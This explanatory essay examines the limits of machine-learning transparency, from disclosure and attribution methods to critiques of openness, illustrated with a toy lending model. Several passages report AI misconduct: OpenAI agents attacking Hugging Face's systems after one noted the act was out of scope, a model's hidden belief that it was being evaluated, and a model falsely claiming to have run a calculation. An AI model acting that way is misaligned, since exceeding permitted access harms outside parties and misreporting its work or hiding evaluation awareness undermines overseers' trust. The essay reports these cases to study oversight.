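# The limits of transparency in machine learning, and how it can make systems seem accurate and neutral

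## What transparency in machine learning means and what is expected of it

Machine learning software works out from examples how to turn an input into an output, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to decide who gets a loan, courts to help set sentences, and advertisers to choose who sees a job posting. Transparency means letting people see a system's code, its data, the numbers inside it, the documents that describe it, or the reasons that accompany its outputs. Many people expect that if they can see a system, they can understand it and hold its owners accountable. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, observes that public debate often treats transparency and accountability as the same thing.

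### How a model comes to behave as it does

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) contrasts ordinary software with the systems produced by Anthropic, the AI developer Amodei heads. In its example, a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed that in, whereas nobody programs in the particular things that a trained model does.

In broad terms, engineers train a model by first choosing a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start at random values. The computer runs the calculation on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this over thousands or billions of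 examples, and the result is the model. Johnson gives the classic example of a program that learns to identify cats from labelled pictures. It sorts new pictures correctly, but its programmers do not know exactly how.

A toy case makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans, using two facts about each applicant: a, the years in the present job, and b, the number of bank accounts. Training ends with nine numbers, and the lender publishes all of them:

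- h₁ = a − 2b + 1, or zero if that comes out negative
- h₂ = −2a + 3b + 1, or zero if that comes out negative
- score = 2h₁ + h₂ − 3, with a loan for any score above zero

An applicant with four years in the job and two accounts has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the score is −1 and the lender refuses the loan. With one account, the same applicant would score 3 and get the loan. With three accounts the score is −1 again, and with four it is 2. A reader can check every step and predict the decision for any applicant, but still can't tell why two or three accounts should lead to a refusal when one or four would not. People with that profile may repay less often, or the lender's records may have included a few defaulters who happened to have two accounts, and training fitted the weights to them. The nine numbers are consistent with both explanations, and no one chose h₁ and h₂ to represent anything.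 The score therefore accounts fully for how the refusal was reached, but it is a very poor reason for refusing the loan.

Large models have billions of weights instead of nine. Their developers choose the general design, the kind of data and the training procedure, but the internal mechanisms form during training. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the light and the trellis but cannot predict where each branch will grow.

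### What goes by the name of transparency

Five rather different things share the word, and much confusion comes from arguing for one of them and delivering another.

Disclosure is a form of transparency in which an organisation publishes code, weights, training data and documentation, or gives outsiders access to them. After a workshop with about 50 people from the news media and universities, Diakopoulos (2016) listed what an organisation might disclose in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*. The list includes the people responsible, the quality of the data, the model's inputs and weights, its error rates, and the fact that an algorithm is being used. Diakopoulos thinks that full source code is usually more than anyone needs. Similarly, car makers publish crash-test results but not their engineering drawings. An organisation can also give outsiders access instead of publishing.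 In November 2026, the developer OpenAI described a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in which four outside organisations evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as a short table of points for a credit decision. The lender's model, with its nine numbers, meets this definition, which suggests that the definition is not very demanding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also requires the model's variables and mechanisms to fit what experts know about the subject. The lender's model fails this stricter definition because no banker could say what h₁ measures.

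A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the fact. The method often builds a simpler model that imitates the original. Research of this type grew quickly after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began to fund it. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. For the refused applicant, an attribution might show that having two accounts lowered the score by 4 points if the method compares the applicant with someone who has one account, but had no effect if it compares the applicant with someone who has three. Both figures are correct, but a person who sees only one of them will get a precise but incomplete idea of the model.

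Researchers can also study a network's internals. The units that compute h₁ and h₂ in the lender's model are called neurons, and a large network has a great many. Early work on image models found some with a clear meaning, including a car detector that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. Language models proved harder to interpret because most of their neurons help represent many unrelated concepts. An Anthropic information sheet compares them to letters of the alphabet, which mean little until they combine. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons that track a single concept, which they call features, and for circuits, which are groups of features that are said to carry out a particular task. Amodei describes a circuit that operates when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and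 Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer technique, which trains one copy of a model to translate internal states into English and another copy to rebuild the original state from the English.

Finally, many language models write out reasoning before or alongside an answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can be read without special tools, but the model generates it, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation behind the output. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which a model wrote that it had run a calculation, but Josh Batson and other Anthropic researchers traced the model's internals and found no sign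 of one. The standard of faithfulness also applies to feature attributions, circuits and any other explanation of a model.

### Where opacity comes from, and what disclosure can do about it

A system is opaque to people who cannot see or understand how it works. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: secrecy by companies and states, a lack of technical skill among the people examining the system, and the scale and nature of machine learning.

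Secrecy is the one barrier to transparency that disclosure can remove. Diakopoulos recounts a 1992 case in which the US Federal Highway Administration refused to reveal how it computed safety ratings for carriers. A plaintiff sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency had to release the weight it gave to each factor. Such a release is very useful when officials design the formula, since each weight records a choice that somebody made and can defend. But the Act covers only existing records, so if a program inferred a person's probable race, used it and never stored it, no request could reveal it.

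Publishing information does little by itself for people who lack the skill to understand it. They need training, or a journalist, regulator or expert witness who can interpret it for them. Johnson makes the related point that transparency is relational, meaning that information has to reach a particular audience in a form that audience can use. Disclosure still helps indirectly, because experts can only interpret documents they have access to.

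Disclosure does not directly reduce the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. The lender had disclosed everything and its model required only school arithmetic, but the reason for the refusal was still missing. Developers of full-scale models are in the same position as the public, and they say so. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work," Amodei wrote in April 2025, calling the situation essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Anthropic says of such models, on the home page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its research on internals, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), opened *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the company's systems, under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand".

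Amodei has a commercial interest here, since the same essay presents interpretability as a future advantage for Anthropic. But the admission also makes a developer's products less attractive to buyers who must justify their decisions, and a direct competitor has made it too. Researchers do have some knowledge of what these models contain. Amodei reports that they found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If that guess is roughly right, the features found represent about three per cent of the total at best, and the researchers had traced only a small number of circuits.

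Since then two leading teams have adopted more modest goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar move at Anthropic, from a long-term programme to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks towards safety work that produces benefits within about 18 months. The teams changed course partly because of urgent practical demand, so the change is weak evidence that full understanding is impossible. Some findings count against that conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, maintain that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed.

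### The case for making systems visible

People demand transparency because they expect that seeing a system will let them know how it works, and that knowing how it works will let them control it, by correcting it, refusing it or punishing whoever misuses it. Johnson sums up this idea in the old phrase "sunlight disinfects", and adds that transparency works partly by prevention, because people who must act in full view are less likely to behave badly. The reasoning has persuaded lawmakers, who have written forms of it into data protection law as a right to an explanation. It has also drawn criticism, above all from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who deny that seeing a system amounts to knowing it.

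Transparency is useful because much of what goes wrong in machine learning systems begins with human decisions, which people can document and inspect even when nobody can interpret the model's weights. People choose the data, alter it to fit, select which features matter and decide whether the model is accurate enough. Johnson lists areas where researchers have found racial or gender bias: predicting where crime will happen and who will commit it, sentencing advice, the targeting of job advertisements, and mortgage lending. An outsider who knows what data went into such a system has a much better idea of where to look for problems.

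Access also makes testing possible. Diakopoulos proposes a law that would let members of the public submit test data to a government algorithm and receive the results. A tester could send in two records that are identical except for race and see whether the outcome changes. This works on any model, however complex, because the tester needs only the inputs and outputs. The test would not reveal why the outcome changed, but a change may be enough of a start for someone trying to prove discrimination. Diakopoulos tried something similar on the ride-hailing company Uber, from outside the company. Uber said that its surge prices encouraged more drivers to go online, but a month of pricing data from Washington, D.C. indicated that the higher prices mostly moved around drivers who were already working.

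People hope transparency will reveal dangerous behaviour in advanced AI systems that ordinary testing would miss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that investigators later read one agent's written reasoning and found that it had described the attack as "outside intended scope" and then decided to continue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model's internal states indicated that it believed it was being evaluated, though its output never mentioned an evaluation. Other methods supported the finding.

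What counts as exposing an error or a bias depends on a few terms that are easily confused. Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct, and it does not show how the model reached them. It means little without the base rate, which is how common an outcome is. If 950 of every 1,000 borrowers repay, a rule that predicts repayment for everybody is right 95 per cent of the time, even though it uses no information about individual borrowers. A lender that advertises 95 per cent accuracy may have a model that does no better than this rule.

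Neutrality means not favouring or disfavouring a person or group without justification, and an accurate model can lack it. Suppose the lender's model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and 40 of them affect the 100 applicants from one district. The model is 95 per cent accurate overall but only 60 per cent accurate in that district. Engineers can often reduce one type of mistake, such as refusing people who would have repaid, but the model then makes more of the opposite type, lending to people who will default. Diakopoulos calls the balance between the two a value judgment, since it determines who is harmed by the errors. Publishing both error rates lets other people dispute that judgment, which may be the most useful thing disclosure does for fairness.

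Transparency is supposed to serve accountability, a relation in which someone must answer for a system's effects to someone able to impose consequences. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose account Johnson adopts and extends. Bovens describes an actor that must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a body of customers. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency provides information for the explanation. With the nine published numbers, a refused applicant could check the lender's arithmetic, but the lender would not have to reply, and nobody would gain the power to overturn the refusal.

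## Arguments that seeing a system is not the same as understanding it

A loan applicant who is refused can see the lender's entire model and still have no reason for the refusal and no power to change it. In *Seeing without knowing*, an article in *New Media & Society*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that making an algorithm visible often leaves people in this position. Other critics have reached similar conclusions by drawing on public finance, software security and the study of government models, though they disagree about how valuable transparency still is.

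### Ananny and Crawford's argument

Ananny and Crawford argue in roughly five steps:

1. People who demand transparency expect that seeing a system will bring knowledge of it, and that knowledge will bring control.
2. They also assume that the truth about the system consists of facts already inside it, so that every newly revealed fact brings an observer closer to the truth.
3. But an algorithmic system is more than code. It includes data, institutions, the people who work with it and the habits they follow, and its effects come from the way these interact.
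4. Someone who looks inside one part will therefore not learn how the whole behaves, and someone who does learn how it behaves may be unable to change it.
5. People who want accountability should therefore look across the system, at how its parts connect, instead of only inside the algorithm.

Ananny and Crawford support the middle steps of their argument with pragmatism, a school of philosophy that judges an idea by how well it works in experience instead of how closely it matches the facts. They concede that critics accuse pragmatists of relativism. I don't think the argument needs pragmatism.

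Someone who thinks that truth is a match with the facts can still agree that the code contains only some of the facts about a lending system, and would also want to know how staff use the score, who can override it and what happens to rejected applicants. Disclosing those facts would still be a form of transparency, covering more of the system. The pragmatist premise matters only for the stronger claim that looking inside a system cannot reveal what it really is. The lender's model is a counterexample to that claim, because its nine numbers fully define its calculation.

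### Ten limitations and what fails in each

Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of transparency, which fall into five groups according to what goes wrong.

One limitation of transparency is that it often works through shame, and some organisations are powerful enough to have little to fear from exposure. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. Once a person's details enter that market, it is often impossible to trace them to their source. If corrupt practices continue after exposure, the public may become more cynical.

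Three more arguments concern the audience. Transparency puts a heavy burden on individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and compare it with what other systems disclose. Professionals guard their expertise, and some use openness to strengthen their authority. Tobacco companies, for instance, drew on public scientific data to keep producing alternative explanations for the effects of smoking. Finally, openness may not make people trust an organisation more. Porumbescu, Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022) reviewed the research on governments and concluded that transparency does not necessarily lead to more trust or better performance.

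In another three limitations, disclosure does harm or distracts people. It can expose vulnerable people to intimidation, and persecuted groups may need secrecy to organise, as the people who ran the Underground Railroad did. An organisation can also bury an incriminating record by handing over hundreds of reams of paper along with it. The third is a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness, which Edward Snowden avoided by giving surveillance files to journalists, who decided what the public needed to know. This seems to be an objection to careless disclosure more than to disclosure itself.

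Two limitations of transparency concern understanding. The first is that people learn how a complex system behaves by changing things and watching what happens, and looking at its parts is a poor substitute. Ananny and Crawford mention children's construction kits whose designers hide some mechanisms so that children can experiment with others. The second is the opacity of scale that Burrell described, which limits even the understanding of a system's builders.

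The tenth limitation is that systems change over time. If the lender retrains its model every month, the nine published numbers describe a model that may no longer be in use when an applicant complains. Even a full record of the code and data would describe the system only as it was when the record was made.

Only the limitations about understanding and time have much to do with machine learning specifically. The others apply equally to a city's published budget, and several have obvious remedies, such as giving a regulator the power to fine companies or requiring companies to keep old versions of their models. The list is therefore better read as a set of conditions under which transparency fails than as proof that it must fail.

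### Engineers with full access

Ananny and Crawford's evidence that access to a system does not guarantee understanding comes from image systems. Google's Photos app labelled Black people as gorillas, face-tracking software from the computer maker HP repeatedly failed to recognise dark-skinned faces, and Nikon cameras mistook Asian people's open eyes for blinking. Many observers presumed that the developers had used too few Black faces in training, but that would not explain why Google's system had earlier mistaken people of all races for dogs. According to Ananny and Crawford, the engineers had total access to the systems but could not say precisely where the problems arose.

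The HP case fits this description poorly. The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam* quotes Tony Welch of HP as saying that the software measured the contrast between a person's eyes and the upper cheek and nose. Welch believed that it had difficulty when the face had too little light. He was guessing, and he blamed the lighting instead of a method that needed more light for some faces than for others. Still, he identified a specific mechanism that engineers could test.

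The Google case is stronger evidence, though it is open to more than one reading. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the company was still preventing the app from identifying gorillas eight years after the error. When journalists searched a collection of 44 images, some of which showed primates, the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Google may have been unable to find the cause, or it may have had a much better model by then but decided that even one more such mistake would be too damaging. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) favours the second reading, describing companies that feared a repeat despite big advances in the technology.

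Similar errors have continued elsewhere. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes how Apple's app confused a late grandmother, a Black woman born in Ghana, with the family's late dog. Access to a model's internals does not guarantee that a company will prevent such errors. But outside testing of the kind Diakopoulos proposed, using varied photographs, could have found the gorilla error before that app's release.

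### Illusion, false hope and the missing audience

Ananny and Crawford use the phrase "transparency illusion" for a promise of accountability that transparency cannot fulfil. They took it from the public finance scholar David Heald, who defines it more narrowly. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, distinguishes nominal transparency, which means complying with the rules on what to publish, from effective transparency, which requires an audience able to obtain, understand and use the information. The illusion is the amount by which nominal transparency exceeds effective transparency. Both can rise at first, but nominal transparency can then keep rising while effective transparency falls. Organisations learn which reporting earns rewards under the rules and get better at producing it.

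Heald's example is the British Treasury. Britain scores well on international measures of fiscal transparency, but for decades the Treasury paid for public projects through partnerships with private companies, which kept the liabilities off its balance sheet. The Treasury denied that it used the partnerships for this reason and said they were better value for money. In May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service, John Manzoni, told a parliamentary committee that keeping the liabilities off the balance sheet had been the key motivation.

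A government can close this kind of gap by publishing clearer accounts, but that would not help in the lender's case, because its nine numbers were already clear.

In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, danah boyd (2016) told a meeting at the European Parliament that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope". boyd's main example was Heartbleed, a security flaw in OpenSSL, public code that protected hundreds of thousands of web servers. A programmer introduced the flaw in 2011, and nobody identified it until 2014. In those years, thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with the code, many businesses had a strong interest in its safety, and everyone agreed on what it was supposed to do. boyd reasoned that if making code public did so little under these conditions, it would do even less for systems when people disagree about what they should do.

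Heartbleed shows that people can overlook a serious flaw in published code. Publication may still have helped, because someone did eventually find the flaw. A similar flaw might have lasted longer in secret code, but boyd doesn't compare the two.

A second example, Facebook's News Feed, is more relevant to machine learning. The feed compares each user's behaviour with other people's, so one can learn little from the algorithm without everyone's data, and releasing that data would violate users' privacy. This is a strong objection to publishing everything, but it does not rule out giving a few trusted examiners access to both the algorithm and the data.

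Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that no one can hold an algorithm accountable unless it has a critical audience, meaning people informed enough to examine it and motivated to do so. They draw on a two-and-a-half-year study of eight models in government and industry, based on interviews, observation and documents. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open source but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people contested the results less because the model was open.

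If the developers were right, the label "open source" reduced the scrutiny that openness was supposed to encourage. But this was their impression of one case, and people may have had other reasons for not objecting, such as a lack of interest.

Another model in the study, Pensim2, which the British government used to simulate pensions, had a different problem. Its developers could see all of it but did not understand some parts. One developer knew how the spreadsheets applied certain parameters but had no idea how anyone had arrived at them. This form of opacity comes from long projects with many contributors, and better records would probably fix most of it.

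Outside reviewers have limits too. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed Pensim2, was well qualified to do so because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question whether that type of model was appropriate.

### Why openness and numbers suggest neutrality

The developers of the 2050 Calculator may have encountered an attitude with a long history. The historian Theodore Porter wrote the standard account in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and restated its argument a year later in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. Porter argues that officials adopt numbers more often because other people distrust them than because they have great confidence in the numbers themselves. An expert whose judgment is under attack can point to a rule that anyone could have applied, and so appear to have made no personal decision.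 Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because strangers can check a calculation without trusting the person who made it.

Cost-benefit analysis developed in this way. A 1936 US law required the Army Corps of Engineers to show that the benefits of a flood-control project would exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways that opposed the projects sent representatives to Congress to challenge the figures, so the Corps had to spell out its methods in more and more detail.

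The rules did not settle everything. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, the president directed that the project be assigned according to the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits. Each agency calculated that balance by its own method and got a result that contradicted the other's. The political fight lasted more than a decade.

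Both agencies could show their working, and both sets of figures depended on a prior choice of what to count. Checking the arithmetic would have shown that each agency had followed its rules, but not whether the rules were fair. Porter's history also gives some support to transparency, however. Although the utilities and railways won few of their disputes, their questions made it very difficult for the Corps to rely on its own discretion. They were in effect the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman think is necessary, with the money and the motive to read the figures.

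Machines acquired a similar authority in nineteenth-century science. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) studies scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes that taught researchers what a typical organ, plant or star looked like. Earlier atlas makers were proud of using judgment to select or compose a typical specimen. From the middle of the nineteenth century, many saw such judgment as a temptation to resist and turned to photographs and automatic recording devices. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity. A machine offered "freedom from will" because it could not favour one theory over another.

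Daston and Galison write that scientists valued the photograph because the camera seemed to remove human agency. Accuracy was not the main attraction, since many paintings resembled their subjects more closely than early photographs did, if only because they had colour. The camera did not remove human agency entirely, because someone still had to choose which liver to photograph and from which angle.

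A model that learns its weights from data can benefit from both kinds of authority. It produces numbers by a fixed procedure, and no programmer wrote its rules, so its owner can present a decision as what the data showed. Publishing the weights may strengthen this impression by suggesting that nothing is hidden. The history makes that reaction plausible but cannot establish how people respond to models today. Researchers have since studied that question in experiments on perceived fairness.

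### Human choices in a fully visible model

Someone inspecting a model's finished weights cannot tell from them which human choices shaped them. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) traces these choices from data collection to the use of the result.

The first problem is the data, where labels on past cases may reflect the prejudices of whoever assigned them, and records for some groups may be sparse or full of errors. The lender's records, for example, cover only people who received loans. If its loan officers used to turn away most applicants from one district, the records contain little about how people there would have repaid. Removing a sensitive characteristic such as race does not solve the problem, because other variables may be correlated with it. Removing those too would discard information that helps the model predict.

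Developers must also choose a target, the outcome the model predicts. De Laat points out that being "fit" for university is subjective, but a training set has to label every applicant as fit or unfit. The lender might have chosen repayment in full, repayment on time or profit per customer, and each could have produced different weights. Boyd gives the example of software that schedules shop workers. Its programmers were told to maximise efficiency for the retailer, and the workers got erratic hours and double shifts without sleep. Inspecting the code would show that it implemented that goal correctly.

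The cost of errors is a third choice, and a short calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose a model estimates that an applicant will default with probability p. Let D be the lender's loss on a default and R its profit on a repaid loan. Lending has an expected loss of pD, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R in lost profit. The lender should therefore lend when pD is less than (1 − p)R, which means when

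p < R / (R + D)

If a lender loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it should accept only applicants whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. This calculation ignores the harm to people who are refused but would have repaid. If the lender counted that harm as a cost A, the limit would become (R + A) / (R + A + D), where R is the profit on a repaid loan and D is the loss on a default. If A were twice R, the limit would rise to 25 per cent. Many more people might then get loans, although the predictions would be the same.

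A choice of this kind would affect the 3 subtracted at the end of the lender's published formula. If training had produced a 1 instead, the applicant with four years in the job and two accounts would score 1 and get the loan. A reader who sees the 3 cannot tell from it whose losses the lender counted.

The lender could also publish these choices and its reasons for them. Its model is misleading mainly because it published the weights but not the decisions that shaped them. This supports the critics' claim that a visible model can look more neutral than it is, but it is also a reason to disclose those decisions, which would be more useful than disclosing the weights alone.

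### Insufficient or useless?

Critics of transparency may mean that it is not enough for accountability, or that it is useless. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. A court, for example, still needs evidence even though it also needs judges with the power to rule.

Ananny and Crawford argue that looking inside a system is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", but they accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. They want to use the limits of transparency to design better forms of accountability, and they ask whether some systems should be built at all.

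Kemper and Kolkman also argue that transparency is not enough, and warn that a label such as "open source" can sometimes make matters worse. Heald expresses "cautious support" for transparency in general and strong support for it in public finance. In Heald's account, optimists and pessimists can agree that some openness makes government more effective and that too much makes it less so. They disagree about what level is best and whether full openness would be worse than none.

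Boyd comes closest to calling transparency useless, saying that it does not help people without the data and doubting that accountability requires it. But boyd also wants society to decide which values matter and hold developers to them. Checking whether developers had complied would probably require some access to the system or its results.

De Laat offers the most practical answer, starting from the position that everyone should see everything and then considering four objections. Publishing training data would invade people's privacy. Publishing a model could help people game it, or stigmatise a group if the model used race or religion as a warning sign. Companies would lose trade secrets, and complex models might remain unintelligible even if they were published.

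The danger of gaming depends on the variables. A hotel that learns that guests' ratings include cleanliness can improve its score by cleaning the rooms, which is what guests want. But the lender's variables only predict repayment, so the refused applicant could close one of the two bank accounts and get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

De Laat concludes that oversight bodies should have full access under a duty of secrecy, while the people affected should receive an explanation of their own decisions. This deals reasonably well with privacy, gaming and trade secrets, and it gives the material to people who are paid to understand it. But the public must then trust the overseers, and the review of Pensim2 suggests that qualified overseers may share the assumptions of the people they are checking. Restricting access also doesn't make a complex model intelligible. De Laat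 recognises this and recommends choosing interpretable models even if they are somewhat less accurate.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) respond to the critics differently in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, arguing that human decisions are opaque too. A judge or loan officer can give reasons, but the reasons do not reveal the mental process that led to the decision. People rely on first impressions and hunches more than they realise, and often invent justifications afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues cite research indicating that prejudicial publicity affects judges, despite their training, much as it affects jurors. They conclude that demanding access to a machine's inner workings sets a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

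Zerilli and colleagues explain the alternative with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three levels of explanation. An observer can explain behaviour by physics, by the design of a mechanism, or by the beliefs and desires of an agent. If someone stayed at home on Saturday, saying that they are saving for a house is enough to explain it, and a list of their brain states would not help. Zerilli and colleagues think that automated decisions should be explained in this everyday way, for example by saying which factors counted most and what would have changed the outcome. They still support a legal right to an explanation.

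In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes the double standard argument and reduces it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI systems. The second premise looks weak, because a bank whose loan officers cannot explain their decisions properly could respond by expecting more of both its officers and its software.

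Psychologists have found some evidence that people apply a double standard. In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the team attributes this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other humans decide. This would explain the double standard, but the standard could still be justified even if people hold it for a bad reason.

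The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for machines in some cases. Their main example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated the wrong angle, and the aircraft's control system pushed the nose down. In everyday terms, the system "believed" the plane was climbing. That explanation omits the most important fact, that the designers had let the system rely heavily on a single sensor. Investigators had to examine the design to discover this.

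The example is convincing about design, but the weakness in that control system was a human engineering choice. The example therefore supports the case for access to engineering documents more clearly than for access to the weights of a trained network.

Their other argument applies directly to machine learning. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures by combining pixel values into a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅. No ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity, so an explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons could only be approximate, and nobody could verify that it matched what the network computed.

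The lender's model has the same problem on a small scale. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that one account would have been enough, which is the sort of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but the model contains no further answer if the applicant asks why the number of accounts matters. A loan officer who gave the same explanation could be asked that question. The officer's answer might be a rationalisation, but the applicant could dispute it and a manager could overrule it.

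Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that people bear more responsibility for machines because they can redesign a machine but not a judge. Machines are easier to examine, too. An auditor can run a model on the same loan application a thousand times, changing one detail each time, but a loan officer shown these variations would remember the first version.

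## Mathematical results on whether a model's internals fix one explanation

An explanation of a model's decision is identifiable if the evidence and the chosen criteria allow only that explanation. Computer scientists have found that several of the main explanation methods do not meet this standard. An auditor who can read every weight in a model, and run it as often as they like, may therefore still be unable to settle why it refused an applicant. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

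The full calculation is a unique account of how a model reached its output. But when someone shortens that account into something a person can use, such as a score for each input or a circuit with a few parts, many different versions may pass the same tests.

### What an attribution leaves open

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used feature attribution methods, score each input by comparing the case with a baseline, which can be a single reference case or an average over the training data.

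SHAP switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every order. Suppose the baseline for the lender's model is an applicant with three years in the job and one account, whose score is 1. The refused applicant has four years, two accounts and a score of −1. Switching the years first raises the score from 1 to 3, and switching the accounts then lowers it to −1. In the opposite order, the accounts lower the score from 1 to −2 and the years raise it to −1. On average, the years contribute +1.5 and the accounts −3.5.

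These two numbers add up to −2, the difference between the applicants' scores. This property, called completeness, means that the attributions always sum to the model's output for the case minus its output for the baseline, or minus its average output if the baseline contains many cases. Linearity requires that when a model adds up a separate calculation on each input, each input receives the attribution that its own calculation would receive alone.

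Neither property guarantees that an attribution will show the applicant what to do. The applicant could take the −3.5 to mean that opening more accounts would hurt the application, but with four accounts the score is 2 and the lender grants the loan.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Two models with a single input show how it arises. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare:

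- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The models f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness alone forces both attributions to be 1. But if the input rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope along the path from 0 to 1. The slope of f is 1 throughout, while the slope of g starts at 3 and ends at −1. Both slopes average 1, so the attribution doesn't show that g is falling at the actual input.

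This pair illustrates the theorem but does not prove it, because g could have been chosen to cause trouble. The theorem covers every complete and linear method, and any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, under two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the case, with part of the baseline lying outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must include functions made of straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

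Under these conditions, any behaviour near the case is compatible with any attribution. The proof works by keeping the model's outputs fixed near the case and changing them elsewhere. Suppose a model outputs 2 − x for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, so that raising the input lowers the output. The input's attribution at 1 is the model's output there, which is also 1, minus its output at the baseline of 0. The attribution is therefore 1 if the model outputs 0 at the baseline, 0 if it outputs 1, and 5 if it outputs −4. A straight line can connect any of these baseline points to the fixed part without changing the model's behaviour near 1.

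A rule might use an attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any such rule, the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1. Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin also gives a total of 1, because each chance is one half.

Because worst cases may be rare and training may seldom produce them, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and a baseline that meets a mild condition. At an input of 1, the attribution differs in sign from the actual slope in more than a quarter of these models. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether someone could tell from the attributions which way to change an input, or whether a small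 change would matter at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. The networks were small by current standards, but they were trained in the ordinary way, so the failures are not limited to specially constructed functions.

The theorem still leaves several ways to learn how a model behaves. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The slope at the case being explained distinguishes f from g, since it is 1 for f and −1 for g, but it is reliable only for very small changes to the input. Anyone with access to the model can also run it on changed inputs.

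Testing a model by running it works well when there are few inputs. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and an auditor wants to know whether changing some inputs by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a group of ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time. By the same formula, testing one input would take five runs, and testing twenty would take about 200 million. For a model like the lender's, the kind of outside testing that Diakopoulos proposed would therefore be more informative than a published attribution.

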